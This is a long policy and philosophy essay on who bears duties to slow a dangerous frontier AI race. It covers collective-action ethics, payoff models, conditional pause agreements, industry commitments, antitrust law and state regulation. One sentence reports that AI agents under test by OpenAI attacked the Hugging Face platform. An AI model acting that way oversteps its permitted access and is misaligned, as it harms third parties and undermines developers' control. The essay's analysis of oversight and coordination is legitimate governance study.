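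Nefsky concludes that the resulting obligation is "imperfect", a term she takes from Kant. People must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but not every time. This explains why Ms Green may take her hike while Ms Lavish has to change how she lives.

Asker objects that Nefsky's account fails the tests Nefsky sets for competing accounts. A solution must identify a reason in the full range of relevant cases, and the reason must be weighty enough that a minor convenience does not outweigh it. If the chance of making a difference is too small to provide such a reason, it is fair to ask why the mere possibility of helping would provide one.

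A frontier developer probably doesn't need to resolve this dispute, since its decisions have a much larger effect than adding a pint to a water tank. Even if its restraint had no measurable effect, on Nefsky's account it could still help as long as the outcome of the race remained open. But the freedom that comes with an imperfect obligation suits a developer less well than a driver. A driver can make up for one Sunday drive by skipping most of the others. A company makes only a few decisions about its most capable models, and any one of them might be the one that matters, so it cannot count on making up for a careless release with a careful one.

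### Taking part in a harm

Even if a developer knew that its rivals would cause the same harm whatever it did, taking part might still be wrong. Parfit's best-known case of this kind is Harmless Torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Nefsky (2023) describes it in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, a thousand people each raise the voltage on a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, together causing tremendous pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

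Jonathan Glover had already discussed a similar case in a 1975 essay. A hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but all of them lose their lunch. Glover answered that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to every villager, which adds up to the same harm as stealing one villager's whole lunch.

That answer does not address the excuse that someone else will do it. A bandit's contribution is tiny but real, whereas a replaceable person may contribute a great deal without changing the result. Nefsky uses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. If he refuses, a less scrupulous chemist will take it and the research will be at least as harmful. Glover's broadly consequentialist approach would have George count only outcomes, and he then seems free to accept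 unless side effects, such as the example he sets, count against it. Nefsky reports that many people still see a strong moral reason for him to refuse, whatever he ought to do all things considered. She has a similar intuition that even the last of the torturers has some reason not to turn the dial.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people take part in a collective action when they act intending to do their part in a joint project, and that each of them is then an author of what the group does. This fits the people inside one company fairly well. An engineer who trains a model and a manager who approves its release are working on the same project, so neither can disown the result by pointing out that a colleague would have done the job. Kutz's account fits rival companies badly, because they are trying to beat each other and have no joint project.

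Other philosophers have tried to do without the shared intention. Wieland and van Oeveren suggest that someone takes part in a harm or benefit just by adding to whatever is causing it, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. That would cover rival developers, since each adds to the pressure to race. Nefsky replies with the example of two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which buys three bars. A third could add a quarter, but the hikers would still get three bars. On Wieland and van Oeveren's view, she has a moral reason to add it, because she would then be taking part in the rescue. Nefsky finds this implausible, which seems right.

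She also separates two questions that discussions of futility often confuse. While an outcome can still be prevented, people can ask why each of them should help to prevent it, but once it is inevitable, they can only ask why they should keep out of it. Complicity may explain why they should keep out, but the duty it supports is a duty to withdraw, and a company could withdraw from the race without making anyone safer. The argument from complicity therefore does not refute the second premise, though it does show that even a developer with no duty to *reduce* the risk may have a duty to stop racing.

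### Knowing about the risk

A more direct accusation is that developers are negligent. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology whose harms can fall on outsiders. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some extra risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit, though he does not think anyone wants to destroy the world. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, described a scenario in which an AI system kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

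Byrnes thought people could be responsible for accidents too. If someone drives with his eyes closed for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, the crash is an accident and it is his fault. Rohin Shah argued similarly in his own comment on the post that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the term that sounded blameless. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he still thought "structural" was often the better description. Without it, he argued, people conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and they overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

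Both are partly right. Incentives explain why a developer cuts its safety tests, but they don't excuse a developer that knows what it is risking. Negligence also bears on what a company should do now, because the standard people will later use to judge its conduct already applies. A well-known American legal test compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the two-lab example with additive risk, a lab that restrained itself unilaterally would lose 30 and save the rest of the world 2,000, so a lab that refused would fail such a test by a wide margin.

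Rob Bensinger, also writing under Krueger's post, pointed out a practical problem with this language: researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work, and so decide that the warning is meant for somebody else. A more basic limitation is that a duty of care mostly covers harm from a company's own products. A developer could fulfil that duty completely by testing its models thoroughly, and a careless rival could still cause the disaster. So negligence gives each developer a strong duty concerning its own models but a much weaker one to do anything about the race.

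### Sharing responsibility for a structure

The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued for a duty to change the structure itself. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) proposes a "social connection model", on which people acquire responsibilities by taking part in social processes that have unjust results. Her model grew out of the movement against sweatshops. As *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains, the movement recognised that shoppers felt responsible for the conditions of distant garment workers although they did nothing morally wrong by buying clothes. Young agreed that shoppers shared a responsibility to work with others to change the system, which she called political rather than moral or legal. This responsibility concerns future action and does not depend on blame, so it still counts as a duty to act.

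Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, apply similar ideas to AI governance. They argue that even if people cannot be held responsible for the existence of structural injustice, every individual and organisation has some responsibility to address it. They focus mainly on equity and inclusion. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use the framework to understand biased AI in health care and to work out who should deal with it.

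A race towards dangerous AI is a slightly awkward example of injustice, because a global catastrophe would also kill or ruin the people racing. The injustice is clearer in how the race distributes risks and benefits. A few companies and their backers take most of the profit, while billions of people bear most of the risk without having agreed to it.

Young argues that people who share responsibility for a process have different amounts and kinds of it, depending on four factors. *Power* is an actor's influence over the process. *Privilege* is how much the actor benefits from it. *Interest* is the actor's own stake in changing it, and *collective ability* is how easily the actor can draw on an existing group to get something done. These differences are Young's answer to the worry that if everyone connected to the AI race shares responsibility for it, nobody in particular has to do anything.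 The table applies the four factors to five participants in the race.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in a safer race | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | High: decides what to train, test and release | High: revenue and influence | Mixed: fears a disaster but also fears losing | Considerable: only a few rivals to talk to |
| Chip supplier | High: sells hardware that several competitors need | High: earns money whoever wins | Mixed: a slower race could mean fewer sales | Moderate: few suppliers, but they compete too |
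| Investor | High for large funders, low for small shareholders | High if the company succeeds | Strong for those whose other holdings a disaster would destroy | Considerable: shareholders can already vote together |
| Employee | Low over strategy, higher for people with rare skills | Often high: pay and shares | Mixed: safety against career | Moderate: colleagues can organise |
| User | Very low | Modest: useful and often cheap services | Strong, though users may not notice the risk | Low, except through consumer groups and elections |

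These ratings are rough, but they show why two participants might have equally strong duties to do different things. A chip supplier cannot make anybody's model safe, but it might be able to make its sales depend on safety commitments from several developers at once. A large investor can ask for those commitments before investing. An engineer can refuse to sign off on an improperly run test, or raise the problem with colleagues. A user who cancels a subscription will probably achieve little, and would do better to put the effort into politics. The developer scores highly on most of the list, so it cannot plausibly leave the problem to its customers.

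The four factors sometimes conflict, and Young's model has no formula for combining them. Garment workers have a strong interest in ending sweatshops but little power to do so. Users of AI are in a similar position, while a chip supplier has power and privilege but a weaker commercial interest in a slowdown. When the people with power have less interest in change, they will need some pressure from the people who have more.

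*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model makes it too easy to play down culpability. Its example is American voters, who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. A company that knowingly released a dangerous AI model could likewise present itself as one participant among millions in an unfortunate structure. But a developer can be to blame for its own careless release and also share a duty to change the conditions that made carelessness profitable.

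On Young's model, each participant is responsible for joining with others to change the structure, and nobody has to succeed alone. The model does not show that a lone competitor can reduce the risk, but it makes that question less important. In *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, Buddeberg draws on Young to argue that this responsibility extends to questioning the norms that guide how people develop and use AI. On that view, a developer cannot defend its conduct just by showing that it followed current industry norms.

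### When a less careful rival would take the lead

Most of these arguments suggest that a developer ought to slow down. The most serious objection is that slowing down may do harm. Each developer has a good chance of making a difference because there are so few of them, but that also makes this objection stronger. If one frontier developer drops back, the least careful of its few rivals may take the lead, whereas other people do not drive noticeably more when one driver stays at home.

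Suppose a careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning a race against one careless rival. If the careful developer wins, the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent. If the rival wins, it is 20 per cent. The overall risk is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 20) = 11 per cent. With more testing, the careful developer could cut the risk from its own model to 2 per cent, but the delay would make it less likely to win. If its chance of winning fell to 30 per cent, the overall risk would rise to (0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × 20) = 14.6 per cent. If its chance fell only to 55 per cent, the overall risk would drop to 10.1 per cent. The extra testing reduces the overall risk as long as the careful developer's chance of winning stays above 50 per cent.

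The objection sometimes succeeds, depending on how much ground a developer would lose and how much more dangerous its rival is. Actual pauses provide some evidence about how much ground is lost, but developers are poor judges of how dangerous their rivals are. Each can say that it must stay ahead because the others are less careful, but only one can be the most careful, so most of them must be wrong. If they all act on that belief, they all race, including the least careful one.

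Even where the objection succeeds, it rules out only a duty to slow down. The careful developer in the example could share its safety methods with its rival. If that cut the rival's risk from 20 to 15 per cent and left the odds of winning unchanged, the overall risk would fall from 11 to 9 per cent, which is better than the developer could do by slowing down a little. It could also publish its test results for customers and governments to see. It should be more careful about other disclosures. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew how capable their rivals were sometimes took more risks. A developer that explained how to make a model more powerful could also help a careless rival catch up.

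Lobbying for a rule that binds everyone avoids the problem, because the rival would have to slow down too. If a rule cut each developer's risk to 2 per cent, the overall risk would be 2 per cent whoever won. One company cannot guarantee that a legislature will pass such a rule, but a developer that asks for regulation of its own industry is hard to dismiss as a hostile outsider.

The least demanding duty is not to obstruct good rules. A developer without enough influence to get such a rule passed may still have enough to help defeat it. It also cannot excuse its opposition by pointing to careless rivals, since they are the reason for wanting a rule that applies to everyone. A developer does not have to support every bill, but if it thinks a particular rule would burden companies without making anyone safer, or would bind only the careful ones, it ought to say which rule it would accept.

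## The case for an industry-wide agreement

Developers could write a rule that binds all of them without waiting for a legislature, through a contract or a public pledge in which each promises to hold back as long as the others do. On this view, the duty to reduce the risk is a joint duty, and developers fulfil it by making an agreement and keeping it. The two-lab example shows why an agreement is attractive, since a lab that holds back alone loses, but both labs gain if they hold back together.

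### Why most products are fairly safe

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that this is most plausibly because companies in established industries pay for most of their own safety failures. Customers avoid products with a bad record, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines or forbid the riskiest shortcuts. Competition can still lower safety, but only to a level that regulators and consumers will generally accept.

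Askell and colleagues expect customers, lawsuits and regulators to put less pressure on AI companies to make their products safe than on companies in other industries. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting for accidents to find out is dangerous when the first serious one might be irreversible. Developers may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Many of the people harmed may not be customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a thousand times worse. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

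When these pressures are too weak, a careful developer loses ground to careless ones. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They conclude that companies have a self-interested reason to solve it, apart from any duty. They also admit that the problem may be mild. In many markets, later entrants have done better than pioneers, and if that is true of AI, speed is worth less and developers have less reason to race.

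### How much trust is enough

On Askell and colleagues' account, a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same. It also helps if the company would gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by cheating, and suffer badly if nobody cooperated. They combine these factors in one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A lab's payoff is *a* if both hold back, *b* if it holds back alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. The lab does better to hold back if

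*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the assurance game between the two labs, where a catastrophe would reduce each lab's payoff by 1,000, the payoffs are *a* = 25, *b* = −70, *c* = 10 and *d* = −50. The inequality holds when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If each lab thinks the other is equally likely to hold back or race, both will therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. If inspectors can show each lab that the other is holding back, *p* rises to nearly 1 and neither has a reason to race.

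In the prisoner's dilemma, where each lab would lose 500 in a catastrophe, the payoffs are *a* = 35, *b* = −30, *c* = 50 and *d* = 0. No value of *p* satisfies the inequality, so a lab wouldn't gain by holding back even if it had proof that its rival was doing so.

Both calculations treat the race as a single decision. If the labs in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choice repeatedly, a lab that cheats gains 15 once. If its rival then races in every later round, the cheat gets 0 each time instead of 35. A lab gains overall by cheating only if the chance of another round is below 30 per cent. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-shot models make cooperation look harder than it is. But they caution that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, since a company far enough ahead would have little to fear from retaliation.

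### How a conditional commitment works

A developer that makes a conditional commitment promises to hold back only if enough others do. A workable version needs four parts:

1. **A limit.** The signatories agree on what they will not do. They might cap the computing power used in a training run, or stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities.
2. **A trigger.** The limit binds nobody until a certain share of developers have signed. A company can then sign without fearing that it will hold back alone.
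3. **Verification.** Somebody whom all the signatories trust checks that each of them is keeping to the limit.
4. **A penalty.** A signatory that breaks the limit loses something, such as a deposit that it paid when it signed.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme of this kind, which Felstead (2026) describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work when the models meet safety thresholds they set in advance.

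The right trigger depends on the kind of risk. Suppose again that five developers are racing and that the chance of a disaster falls from 10 to 2 per cent once three of them hold back. If exactly three sign, each knows that leaving would return the risk to 10 per cent, so none can rely on the others to hold back in its place. If all five sign, any one could leave without changing the risk, and each will be tempted to. With weakest-link risk, the agreement needs every developer, so the most reluctant one has a veto.

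Some limits are much easier to verify than others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, but inspectors inside the company could tell them apart.

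To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to be larger than the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gets 50 by racing against a rival that holds back and 35 by holding back too, so the expected penalty has to exceed 15. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be above 30. With weakest-link risk, one lab's cheating restores the whole 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. That lab then gets only 40, so an expected penalty above 5 is enough.

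A penalty just above 15 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, so the labs still need to trust each other. With a penalty of 20 for racing alone, a lab would have to be about 86 per cent confident that its rival would comply before holding back. At a penalty of 40, the required confidence falls to about 55 per cent. Paying the penalty to the lab that kept its word also helps, because that lab then loses less when its rival cheats. With a penalty of 20, this lowers the required confidence from 86 to 67 per cent.

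The two labs are identical, which makes their problem easier than the one real labs face. The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the players can differ. One of its four outcomes is "Trust", where both players would like to pause but fear betrayal, much as in the assurance game. Another is "Subversion", where the leader is willing to pause and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. Proof that the leader had stopped would encourage such a laggard to race, so an agreement would need a penalty based on what the laggard stands to gain.

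### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk from its models it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs in time, but some other signatories missed the deadline.

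Publication is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check, so missed deadlines are a bad sign for the rest. Each company also promised to keep to thresholds it set itself, whether or not its rivals complied, and there was no common inspector and no fine for breaking the promise. Signing therefore did not reduce a company's risk of being undercut by rivals.

Other industries have had mixed results with self-regulation. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemicals industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which companies that run nuclear plants inspect one another and share good practice. Analysts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

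Anthropic came closer to a conditional commitment in an essay that Felstead discusses, on AI systems capable of building their own successors. It said it expected, but did not promise, to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but it left those terms open.

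On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that safety work was falling behind. He also pointed to an incident in July, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He did not propose a halt. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and the law firm Holland & Knight set out his plan:

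1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. For example, a model that reached a given capability would need to pass specified safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it.
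3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with others, including authoritarian ones.

The first step provides verification, and the second would set the limit. Amodei did not say what a company would lose by breaking its word in either step. He thought the most effective method was regulation, which also applies to companies that refuse to cooperate. He also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination might need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law, which protects competition.

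His rivals reacted quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan and that Musk's mentioned no policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not back the plan in those first days. If the risk is weakest-link, meaning that it depends on the least careful developer, Meta's absence alone could defeat an agreement.

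Even the easiest step, giving evaluators employee-like access, has proved difficult. By December, the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei himself wrote in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

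Meta did sign a later and weaker commitment, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. On 3 December, according to CNA, officials and the companies set dates for some of it:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
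| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates let outsiders see whether a company is late, but none of the measures slows any company down. Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews its compliance. The Accord may make individual models safer, but it doesn't change the incentive to race.

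### The antitrust obstacle

Companies have promised so little partly because a stronger agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements among rivals simply to produce less, and a joint promise to develop and release fewer models looks a lot like one.

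In Felstead's analysis, the legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to each other. If each company decides by itself to pause after a failed test, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause together carries the most risk. An arrangement in which each company signs separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause work, but they are also evidence of an agreement among competitors.

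Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in California on 18 September. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages and an injunction. They rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement that some conversations would need a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof of intent.

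The plaintiffs allege that subscriptions are worth less if models improve more slowly, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action of this kind. The ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the same case as the other companies but does not decide whether anyone broke the law. A few days earlier, non-profit organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026). All of these companies except Meta are therefore being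 sued both for allegedly slowing down together and for continuing development.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had sought to attach an AI exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration was unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning the creation of barriers that protect established companies from new competitors (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Senator Josh Hawley said "No to the antitrust exemption" on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley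 Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants to make companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause damage.

Others think that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. The legal argument for extending this to a pause relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which courts can accept a restriction on competition if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For instance, someone who sells a bakery can promise not to open another one next door, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the first. Developers could likewise argue that joint safety testing is a legitimate project and that the tests would achieve little if anyone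 could release a model that failed them. A promise not to release failed models would then be ancillary to the testing, and its purpose would be to prevent a catastrophe.

A 1978 Supreme Court decision is an obstacle to an industry-wide agreement. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But he expects companies' lawyers to worry about years of litigation, even if the companies might eventually win.

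The ancillary argument looks reasonable for an agreement to test models jointly and withhold the ones that fail. It is much weaker for a general limit on the speed of development, because slowing down is the whole purpose of that agreement and the restriction supports no other joint project. Kanter's remark does not make the argument for such a limit stronger, since he also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products.

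### The cartel objection

Some critics think antitrust suspicion of such agreements is justified. Companies in many industries would like to compete less, and "safety" is a respectable reason to give. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Audits cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so they burden the small one more. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that developers who help set a safety threshold may also be helping to decide when a rival's model reaches the market. The inspectors may not be neutral. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes family and funding ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluation organisation Amodei named as a model, and reports that Anthropic is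 paying the consultancy Accenture a billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator.

Askell and colleagues mention price wars as another collective action problem. The companies would all be better off without one, but everybody else benefits from the low prices. So even if competition hurts the competitors, a pause is in the public interest only if it prevents enough harm to outsiders to outweigh customers' loss of better and cheaper products.

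The two-lab example assumes that holding back cuts each lab's market earnings from 50 to 45. If slower competition instead let them charge more and earn 60 each, both labs would want the agreement even if it did nothing for safety. Their eagerness to sign would then be no evidence that they were worried about a catastrophe. Outsiders would need other evidence, such as whether the labs accepted inspectors they had not chosen and limits that cost them money.

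Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture before his essay appeared. He said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training (Fortune, 2026). If a limit binds only the leaders, companies behind them can catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel normally wants. But a smaller company loses the exemption once it reaches the frontier and becomes a serious rival, and by then the companies already there would have written the standards and picked the inspectors.

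The objection is strongest against a wide exemption that companies would administer themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse", but they still see a place for properly structured safety talks as a stopgap until there is real leadership in Washington. Critics of an exemption can agree with Amodei that developers should discuss safety while disagreeing with him about whether that requires suspending any law.

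The lawyers' advice in Mondaq suggests how such talks could work. Companies would define the collaboration narrowly, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible, and continue to decide independently when to train and release their models. Government guidance from 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks offers a precedent. Developers could warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models in much the same way. But they could not agree to limit how fast they develop AI, which is the agreement that matters if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The critics' approach would protect competition but leave that form of the race unsolved, at least until a government acts.

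### A duty to ask

If an agreement to slow down is illegal, developers may seem to have no duty to make one, since breaking the law is not usually permissible. An illegal pact would also be a bad way to prevent a catastrophe, which weakens the argument that preventing a large enough one would justify breaking the law. The companies could not ask a court to enforce the penalties, and they would have to hide the inspections that are supposed to create trust. Each company would then do better to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

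The legal bar is narrower than companies might like to think. It does not stop a developer from testing its own models and deciding on its own to delay them, and it permits many kinds of joint safety research. Congress can also change it, and companies can use the Justice Department's business-review procedure to ask how the department would respond to a planned collaboration. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

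The bar therefore changes the duty from making an agreement to seeking permission for one. Suppose that two neighbours share a dangerous wall but need a permit to rebuild it. They have no duty to start building without the permit, but they ought to apply for it, and lacking one is hardly an excuse if they never applied. Likewise, developers who believe that an agreement would prevent a catastrophe ought to ask for permission to make it, and each can ask separately, before the others have agreed to anything.

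The companies could answer much of the cartel objection by requesting only what safety requires and accepting inspectors they do not choose. Asking for a broad exemption makes a refusal like Hawley's more likely. A company has done little to fulfil its duty if it asks for more than it needs, is turned down, and then cites the refusal as its reason for racing.

An official answer may not be enough for companies to go ahead safely. The Justice Department can say it would not object to a plan, but lawyers writing in Mondaq note that such guidance governs only how the agencies use their own enforcement powers. State authorities and customers could still sue, although a court might give the guidance some weight. A cautious developer might therefore reasonably refuse to sign until Congress acted. It would still have to explain what it was doing to get Congress to act, and why it was not taking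 the steps that need nobody's permission.

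## The case that the duty falls on states

A government that can permit developers to slow down together can also require them to. It needs no antitrust exemption, and no single company can veto its decision. On this view, the duty to reduce the risk belongs mainly to states, because they are agents, their laws can change every competitor's incentives at once, and dealing with such problems is part of their purpose. If so, the fourth premise of the case against any duty is false, at least within each state's borders.

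### What a law can do that a promise cannot

The main reason for doubting that frontier developers can have a duty together is that, as a group, they have no way of reaching a decision, whereas a state does. Legislators may disagree bitterly, but a vote settles the matter and binds the losing side, and officials and courts then carry out the decision. A president who opposes regulation makes it harder for a state to act, but the state still can, just as a company can act when its board is divided. It is also fairly clear who has to do what, since legislators ought to pass the law and officials ought to enforce it.

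The race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much a common rule could achieve. Five evenly matched and fully hostile teams each choose safety precautions of 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk of disaster, which none of them can lower much alone. If a law requires precautions of at least 0.6, every team would still prefer to go lower, so they all stay at 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. Each team still has a one in five chance of winning, because the law slows them all equally. Its expected payoff triples, from 0.04 to 0.12, because a team that wins is now three times as likely to avoid a disaster. This assumes that the law covers all five teams and that inspectors can tell 0.6 from 0.2.

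In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a state because promises between people who fear one another are worth little without a power that can enforce them. Most later philosophers are less pessimistic, but many agree that governments should provide what people acting separately cannot, such as flood defences and clean air. A state collects taxes and demands obedience partly in return for protection, so it cannot treat protection as optional, and its duty is stronger than a bystander's.

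### What the experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts on who was responsible for dealing with 24 AI risks. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose models had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had the same ratings for most risks. Members of the public mostly got 2 or 3. One expert wrote of governance actors, "It ultimately falls on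 them to protect the public".

These ratings are weaker evidence for a duty than they appear. A government could get a 5 because it ought to act, because it is able to, or because its inaction would help to cause the harm. The experts gave a single rating covering all three, as the study acknowledges, so nobody can tell which they had in mind. But the case against any duty depends on distinguishing ability from obligation. A high rating might mean only that governments should slow the race, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that they can.

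On average, the experts in the study gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). The figure fell by more than half, to about 7 per cent, if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce AI risks. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyberattack, it fell by less than half, from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The experts may therefore see competitive dynamics as one of the more treatable AI risks, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty around these figures.

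The study did not define the pragmatic efforts, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. It also grouped companies with governments, so the improvement cannot be credited to governments alone. There is even more reason for caution about the absolute numbers, because the experts are specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. They also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. Finally, the study counted either a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars or more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, and the financial loss is much easier to imagine happening by 2030.

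### What the largest companies admit to

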